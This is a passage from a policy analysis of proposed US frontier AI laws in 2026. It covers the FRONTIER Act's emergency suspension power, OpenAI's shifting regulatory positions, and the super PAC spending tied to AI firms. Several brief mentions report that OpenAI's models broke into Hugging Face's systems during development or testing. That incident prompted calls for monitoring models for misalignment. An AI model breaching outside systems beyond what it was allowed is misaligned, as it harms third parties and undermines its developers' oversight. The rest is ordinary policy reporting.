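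In the blueprint, Khan warned about this gap. Under the bill, it could last about six months for incident reports and a year for frameworks if the Under Secretary met every deadline. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Its statement appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Trahan's office.

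Even so, the revision won over some critics of the June draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had been wary of preemption in OpenAI's blueprint, called the new bill "meaningfully better". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

### An emergency power to stop a model

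The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, internal use or development if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers could still launch models without prior approval, and the government would have to justify any suspension after ordering it.

Suppose the Secretary serves a developer with a provisional order on 1 March. The Secretary must first have given the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The developer can ask for a hearing by 11 March, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. Until there is a final order, courts may intervene only over a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings. The developer can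 challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These limits partly address the fear that officials would use a veto to punish companies they dislike. The Secretary must give written reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders. But a company could still lose 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was justified. Anthropic had suggested requiring officials to go to court for every remedy, which would protect developers better but might be slower in an emergency.

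The bill would also take some power away from the White House. Its emergency procedure would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but they could still use them for others, such as keeping a model from foreign spies, so the bill might not have prevented the June action against Anthropic. A company could also get a court to declare an informal request unenforceable, but this would change little for requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was already free to refuse.

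The bill's weak point is that the Secretary might not learn of a danger in time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours, but the bill doesn't require a verifier to examine each model before release. OpenAI's blueprint would produce a test result, but nobody in government could use it to stop a launch under the same law. The two would work better together, with CAISI testing models and the Secretary acting on the rare alarming result.

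### OpenAI's September requests

On 9 September, Lehane urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation before it adjourned. He promised support for bills that "materially raise the safety bar", even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had passed:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks.
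- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, but did not say which. He wrote that the company had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He cited Astra, OpenAI's evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution". The Next Web reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of the four bills on 8 September, although Lehane's post the next day described all four as on their way to him.

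The endorsements are somewhat at odds with OpenAI's July advice to the states, because SB 813 deals with the kind of technical assessment that Lehane had wanted to leave to the federal government. In September he still preferred a federal system but now thought California could help establish the rules until there was one. He added that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". The FRONTIER Act wouldn't preempt two of the bills, because it lets states protect minors and wouldn't affect a rule for DNA companies. Its effect on the two bills about assessors and auditors is less certain, because it prevents states from placing new auditing duties on AI developers but doesn't clearly stop them from regulating the auditors.

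In its blueprint, OpenAI had asked for incident reports only about deployed models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it wanted Congress to require developers to monitor their models for misalignment and to promptly notify any other organization whose security a model breached during development or testing.

But the September post did not ask for the government to have the power to stop a release, and on this point OpenAI's June position was unchanged. The only required evaluation in the post was OpenAI's own, which Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

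Elsewhere in the post, Lehane moved closer to supporting outside limits, asking governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". In June, OpenAI had left it to the developer to decide how to respond to a bad test result. A binding safety bar would restrict that choice and could apply well before release. Lehane's request left room for stronger rules, but it wasn't yet a proposal for them because he didn't specify where the bar should be or who would enforce it.

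A few days later Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had already asked Congress for such a mandate in its June blueprint, but now it supported the version in an actual bill. CBS doesn't report any support from Lehane for the emergency orders. The bill isn't "capability-based" in the way OpenAI wanted, since it covers developers based on computing power, revenue and spending.

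### A stalled bill and a new Congress

The FRONTIER Act made little progress in the House. In late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its sponsors, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As a single package, the Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft.

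McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI in mid-September but saw no quick way forward. Roll Call linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation. The FRONTIER Act would give him a national standard, which he wants, but it would also create an official with rulemaking power. That conflicts with his March recommendations, in which he opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI. The bill would also limit what Trump could do about a dangerous model.

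After the November midterms, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democratic committee chairs will then decide whether it gets a hearing.

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws. House Democrats rejected the June draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for only three years, so they may prefer federal rules that leave states free to be stricter. Trump would have little reason to sign such a law, since he mainly wants Congress to end separate state rules. If he vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

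## How commentators judged the size of the split and OpenAI's motives

Journalists disagreed from the start about how far apart OpenAI and the White House were. On 3 June 2026 Politico called OpenAI's proposal "a significant split" from Trump's order. The same evening, SiliconANGLE wrote that the proposal "differs slightly" from the order.

Politico and SiliconANGLE emphasize different parts of the paper. Politico bases its judgment on two of OpenAI's proposals, which are to make testing compulsory and to have CAISI run the tests instead of the NSA. SiliconANGLE covers the change of agency, Lehane's complaint about the classified benchmark, and Altman's praise for the order, but doesn't mention compulsory testing. "Slightly" is a fair summary of the split if one considers only the facts SiliconANGLE reports.

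Stanciuc, at The Next Web, focused on Altman's opposition to approval requirements, which Trump's order doesn't create, so Altman looks like the president's ally in that account. The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal presented the blueprint as a list of requests in a negotiation that had barely begun. OpenAI wanted a larger role for CAISI, more disclosure of test results and more oversight of recursive self-improvement. Lehane told reporters that the relationship between labs and government would "evolve" and that "we're going to need to even do more".

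Politico was the most accurate about the design of the testing system, since only Congress can make a test compulsory. But Politico, SiliconANGLE and Bloomberg all left out state laws. OpenAI would replace state duties with federal ones, while the White House would mostly just remove them. That difference is easy to miss when comparing the blueprint with the June order, because the order doesn't deal with state law.

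Mowshowitz gives a reason to think the gap was smaller than Politico suggested. He considers Trump's order "not all that voluntary", because labs will cooperate when officials are alarmed. If so, legally requiring labs to submit models would change less than it seems to. The delay to GPT-5.6 three weeks later supports his view. But he thinks the choice between CAISI and the NSA is important.

By September the two sides were further apart. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while OpenAI was asking Congress that month for mandatory rules. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

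### Four explanations and the evidence each would need

The Institute for Security and Technology noted that most early commentary asked why OpenAI had written the paper at all. There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts somewhat different behavior:

- OpenAI is worried about severe risks. It would then support rules that cost it money, including some with no commercial benefit, and keep supporting them when nobody was forcing it to.
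- It wants predictable rules. It would accept quite strict duties if they were uniform and came with clear thresholds and deadlines, and would object mainly to secrecy and surprises.
- It wants to head off state laws or federal licensing. It would ask for preemption whatever Congress offered in return, and would back a mild bill when a tougher one looked likely to pass.
- It wants a commercial advantage before selling shares to the public. Its positions would follow the timetable of the share sale, and its proposals would burden competitors more than itself.

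These explanations can all be partly true, and people at OpenAI may support the paper for different reasons. The company's earlier record helps to distinguish between the explanations.

### What OpenAI wanted in March 2025

Fifteen months before the blueprint, Lehane (2025) sent OpenAI's proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing Trump's AI Action Plan. He wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that took part would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from some state laws.

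| | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Department in charge | Commerce, perhaps through a remodeled AI Safety Institute | Commerce, through CAISI, the same institute renamed, or another Cabinet-level official |
| State laws on frontier safety | Preempted for companies that take part | Preempted once a federal framework is in place |
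| Liability | Protections for companies that take part | No "blanket safe harbors" |

In 2025, OpenAI's position on compulsory testing was closer to Trump's June order than to its own later blueprint. But it already favored the Commerce Department, so its preference for CAISI was not a reaction to the NSA's new role.

OpenAI has also consistently wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 Lehane complained of 781 state AI bills and argued that state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. As an example of a law to preempt, he cited SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. By June 2026, OpenAI was praising the states as "valuable laboratories" whose work Congress should adopt. It still wanted Congress to preempt their frontier safety laws, but now offered much more in return.

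### Changing sides in Illinois

OpenAI's support for those state laws was recent. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the company had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. The description fits the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act introduced in February, whose safe harbor could have protected even careless developers. Within weeks of complaints from its employees, OpenAI dropped that bill and endorsed the much stronger SB 315. It then presented SB 315 to Congress as part of a national consensus.

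OpenAI may have switched because it listened to its researchers, or because it saw that SB 315 was going to pass and decided to help make it the national standard. It still seems to prefer milder bills. On 21 July it endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts that was weaker than the version Anthropic had endorsed weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

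### Political groups and the people who fund them

OpenAI's critics pay at least as much attention to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported when the network launched in August 2025 that it would align with the pro-industry stance of David Sacks, who later helped stop the May version of Trump's order.

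Three sources provided almost all of its money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that it had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, together a third of the total. The Brockmans had committed to $50 million, according to the Brennan Center. But *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 1 October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the remaining $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction".

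Field's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Donates $25 Million to Pro-Trump Super PAC* reports that the couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in September 2025. It was the largest gift in that fundraising period. The donation may have helped OpenAI's access to the White House, but it preceded the blueprint by nine months and is weak evidence of why OpenAI wrote it.

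In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group represented its views.

The denial leaves out Lehane's part in setting up the network. OpenAI told Transformer that the network's founders consulted him but that he is not currently involved. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked.

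Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI itself has paid for any of the network's work. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI", since he also said that Leading the Future funds his group. Public records can't resolve the dispute, as Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the network. The evidence supports the complaint that OpenAI left out Lehane's role, but doesn't establish that the company controls the network today.

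OpenAI's staff are divided too. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees gave over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Public First, the main rival network, has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

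| Group | Known funders | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Light regulation and one national rule |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future, according to Leamer; it doesn't disclose its donors | Campaigns against stricter AI rules |
| Public First | Amodei and others; Anthropic funds an associated nonprofit | Stronger safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance | Seven OpenAI employees, among others | Tighter rules for frontier companies |

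The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on money in politics, put giving by AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million before the midterms. The center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes this as an open effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies, modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's. The donors it names include OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Anthropic. But because the total combines giving by companies and individuals, it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that the company itself gave nothing to super PACs.

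### The campaign against the author of a law OpenAI praised

The clearest conflict between OpenAI's paper and its president's political spending was in New York. The paper recommended the state's RAISE Act as a model for Congress. Three weeks later, Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, lost a Democratic congressional primary after Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

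Transformer reports that by then Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act and Build American AI had endorsed SB 315. The two groups had run a $10 million campaign for preemption in 2025. Their new positions followed OpenAI's quite closely, either because OpenAI had influence or because both could see where the states were heading.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, has an explanation for why the network would endorse a law and still attack its author. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's input can expect to become a target. That would give OpenAI's president a way to influence future legislation even while his company supports the most recent law.

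The strategy has not worked well so far. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told him that the companies had underestimated public hostility to data centers and AI. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

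### Which explanation fits best

A wish for predictable rules fits nearly everything OpenAI has done. In 2025 Lehane asked for a single "front door" to the federal government. The blueprint twice promises "regulatory certainty" and asks for a deadline for every test and clear rules on retesting. Lehane's first complaint about the June order was that companies didn't know when they would cross the threshold. Senate Democrats also called the administration's approach to AI "unpredictable" in August (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). But that wish doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up voluntary testing, since a voluntary scheme can also have published criteria.

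There is also good evidence that OpenAI wanted to block state laws, because it asked for preemption in both documents. But if that were its only aim, it could have simply supported the White House's March recommendations, which offered preemption without federal duties on frontier risk. A skeptic could answer that this kind of preemption had little chance in a Senate that had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, so OpenAI had to accept federal duties to get any preemption at all. The blueprint also gave Congress an alternative to licensing at a time when Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters were calling for mandatory testing.

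Real concern about severe risks best explains why OpenAI's position changed after 2025. Mythos had since shown how dangerous a model's hacking skills could be, and OpenAI had seen early signs of recursive self-improvement. Its proposal to have outsiders measure that progress would expose some of its most sensitive research, with no obvious commercial benefit. OpenAI also asked for stronger rules in September, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. But concern doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI would still let a developer release a model that had failed or not finished its test.

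The planned share sale is the weakest explanation for OpenAI's proposals. OpenAI was preparing for a listing later in 2026 that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to Claims Journal, which would be a good reason to avoid expensive rules. But Anthropic filed confidentially for its own share sale the same week and then proposed stricter rules than OpenAI's, including a power to block releases. By late June, Semafor reports, OpenAI was considering delaying its listing, yet its requests to Congress grew. Ordinary commercial interest, which exists with or without a listing, is easier to see in details of the proposals, such as the right to release a model when testers miss their deadline.

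OpenAI seems to have wanted a single national rule for years and to have become willing to accept more regulation to get it. It is unclear from the record how much of that new willingness came from fear of the technology and how much from fear of state laws. If OpenAI supported a bill that required testing without preempting state laws, concern about risk would look like a much more important motive than the wish to displace those laws.

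### Verdicts on the paper as a whole

Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of AI companies, called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document, well exceeding expectations". But he would be fine with OpenAI's position only if the political groups the company supports also adopted it and stopped using underhanded tactics. The groups moved towards the first condition by endorsing RAISE and SB 315, though they kept funding candidates opposed to strict regulation. They did badly on the second. Days after OpenAI's 1 June statement condemned fake grassroots campaigns, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, according to Transformer.

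Khan set aside OpenAI's motives and asked what the plan would need to work. She considers the blueprint one of the first comprehensive frameworks that a frontier developer has given policymakers, but thinks its main contribution may be to show how much work it leaves to government. OpenAI anticipated this criticism in the blueprint, where it offers "guiding principles" and expects policymakers, companies and technical experts to refine the details. Leaving details open is reasonable for hiring rules or test methods, but less so for the threshold and the length of the deadline, which largely determine how strict the law would be.

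Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that the proposal "seems reasonable", though his job means he is not the best guide to what independent readers thought. OpenAI describes that job as research, not lobbying, according to SmarterX. After Ball suggested that the White House discourage American companies from using Chinese models, Sacks asked whether he was confessing to "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect one's own company from competitors. The same suspicion could apply to any rulebook written by a leading lab.

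People who preferred the White House's lighter approach had several reasons to dislike the blueprint. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against state AI laws, and a group it backs opposed both RAISE and SB 315, two of the three laws OpenAI wants Congress to build on. OpenAI's plan does partly address the fear that licensing would lead to censorship, since CAISI couldn't refuse a release.

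The blueprint has no good answer to the argument Sacks made to Trump in May, that a voluntary review might become compulsory. Two weeks later, OpenAI asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Lehane told reporters that "these first steps" had to come before "the additional pieces", which is much the progression Sacks had warned about. Whether that counts against the blueprint depends on whether stricter rules will be needed. Sacks sees it as a reason not to start, while Mowshowitz worries more that Congress will pass one law and then stop.
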